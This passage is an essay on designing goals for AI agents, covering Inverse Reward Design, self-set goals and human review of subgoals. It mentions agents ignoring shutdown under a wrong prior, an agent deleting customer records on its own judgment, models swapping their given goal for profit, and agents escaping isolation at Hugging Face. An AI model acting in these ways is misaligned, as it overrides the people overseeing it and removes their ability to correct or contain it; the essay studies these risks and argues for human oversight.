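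Animals are more an inspiration for giving artificial agents bounded needs than evidence that doing so would limit their behavior. Homeostatic reinforcement learning shows how an agent could get its rewards from bounded needs, and animals clearly have some. But a squirrel with an ordinary appetite buries far more nuts than it can eat at once, so bounded needs can also lead to a lot of preparation. The squirrel may not go further because its time and strength are limited, and a machine might not have the same limits.

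### Treating a stated goal as evidence

An agent can take its stated goal as final, or as a clue to what the person who wrote it wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for the second approach. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. If Rob then comes across lava and takes the reward function literally, he may go through it.

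Rob can avoid this if he takes into account where Alice designed the reward. She chose it because it produced good behaviour in the training environment, which had no lava. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour there, so her choice gives no information about what she thinks of lava. In symbols,

$$P(w^{*}\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto P(\tilde w\mid w^{*},\tilde M)\,P(w^{*})$$

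Here *w̃* is the reward Alice wrote, *w*\* is the reward she really wants Rob to maximise, and *M̃* is the training environment. The first term on the right is high if *w̃* leads to good behaviour in *M̃*, as judged by *w*\*. The second is Rob's prior.

Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step loses 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. Rob's prior gives equal probability to three possible rewards for lava.

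| What Alice may think lava is worth | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. The short route has an average value of 6, so he still takes it if he maximises the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have him compare the worst cases, which are −4 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so he takes the long route.

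The experiments used simulated maps, with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the program could mistake lava for a target, and the robots that used the method did worse because they had to infer both a suitable reward and how uncertain to be about it from terrain the program had already classified. No human designers took part, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles the mistakes people make.

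Rob's caution can also work against Alice, because he would avoid the unfamiliar square even if it were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare possible reward functions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence. If Alice had written one for a volcanic island, Rob would have known about lava.

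A more serious objection is that the method depends on the prior. Suppose Rob's prior includes only the possibilities that lava is worth 0 or +10. The short route's worst case is then 6, and he walks into the lava while following the method perfectly. Further evidence can't correct him, because the formula multiplies the prior by the evidence, and a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the method is unlikely to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that the same kind of error can make an agent ignore an instruction to shut down. An agent that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to obey, since the instruction may reveal something about it. But an agent with a wrong prior can become confident in the wrong goal and see no reason to stop.

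The designer no longer has to list every danger, but she still has to allow for the possibility that unfamiliar things are bad.

Human evidence supports this approach more directly than it supports the other designs. People interpret one another's words in context. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. People also seem to use rewards this way. In a 2019 study cited by Abel and Ho, Mark Ho and colleagues concluded that people teach by using rewards and punishments to communicate. For example, a parent may praise a child for stepping back onto the pavement. If the child treated the praise as a reward to maximise, they would step off again to earn more. This is a good reason to treat rewards from people as evidence, but it doesn't show that engineers choose reward functions in the way the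 formula assumes.

### Goals an agent sets for itself

A designer can also let the agent choose its own goals, which is most useful when nobody knows which skills it will need. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises treating learning as finding the solution to one task, after which the agent can stop. An agent that keeps setting itself new goals has no such end point. It can practise what it can nearly do and build later skills on earlier ones.

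Self-set goals could also help in everyday use. Suppose a company asks an agent to update its website, and the agent notices that the nightly backups have been failing for a month. An agent that pursues only the stated goal leaves the backups alone. One that sets its own goals might fix them, which the company would probably welcome. But it might also decide that old customer records are a security risk and delete them.

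The drawback of letting an agent invent its own goals is that people can no longer predict what it will pursue. A developer can test it on the goals users are likely to give it, but not on goals it hasn't invented yet. Two copies of the agent may also develop differently if they start with different experiences.

Some evidence suggests that more freedom can lead to worse decisions. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) cites a 2025 study by Seungpil Lee and colleagues in which language models played slot machines. The models went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own targets and bet sizes. However, a model that can make only small bets takes longer to lose its money, whatever its goal. To isolate the effect of self-set goals, the experimenters would have to let the models choose a target while keeping the bets fixed.

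If an agent can set goals, someone has to decide who may revise them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes two loops for agents that work on long tasks. A fast inner loop keeps the agent close to its current goal. A slow outer loop changes the goal if the agent keeps straying from it, on the assumption that the goal fits the situation poorly.

This assumption is risky if the agent runs the outer loop itself. Arike and colleagues' fund managers strayed from cutting emissions because they kept receiving emails pressing them to make a profit. If they had run such an outer loop, they could have taken their repeated failures as a sign that the goal was wrong and replaced it with profit. The straying alone isn't enough to tell whether the goal or the agent is at fault, so it is safer for the agent to report the problem and let a person decide.

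A person can't approve every subgoal. If an agent forms 200 a day and each takes a minute to check, reviewing them takes more than three hours. A sensible compromise is to let the agent form subgoals freely within limits, such as which files it may change, and have it ask before going beyond them or adopting a new final goal. In the website example, it would report the failing backups and offer to fix them. This keeps most of the benefit of noticing the problem, but the company may lose another night's data while the agent waits for an answer. The compromise also relies on limits that the agent can't bypass, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past theirs, since they were supposed to be working in isolation.

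O'Neill and colleagues recommend giving priority to tool-like systems that increase people's autonomy over AI agents. A middle course is to let agents set their own goals while they practise in simulated worlds, then give them fixed goals when they are deployed. The agents would keep their skills, and their mistakes in practice would harm nobody. But they might also keep some of their motives. One agent trained to collect a coin at the end of a video game level kept running to the end after the coin was moved. Similarly, an agent that had practised exploring might keep exploring when its user wanted it to stop.

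Evidence from humans supports the claim that self-set goals can organise learning. The students in the alchemy game chose their own potions without extra pay, and did much better on the final test than most of the language models. This evidence has no bearing on who should be allowed to revise a machine's goals. People generally have a right to change their minds about what they want from life, but that right doesn't come from being good at choosing goals, and an agent wouldn't gain it by learning to choose them well.
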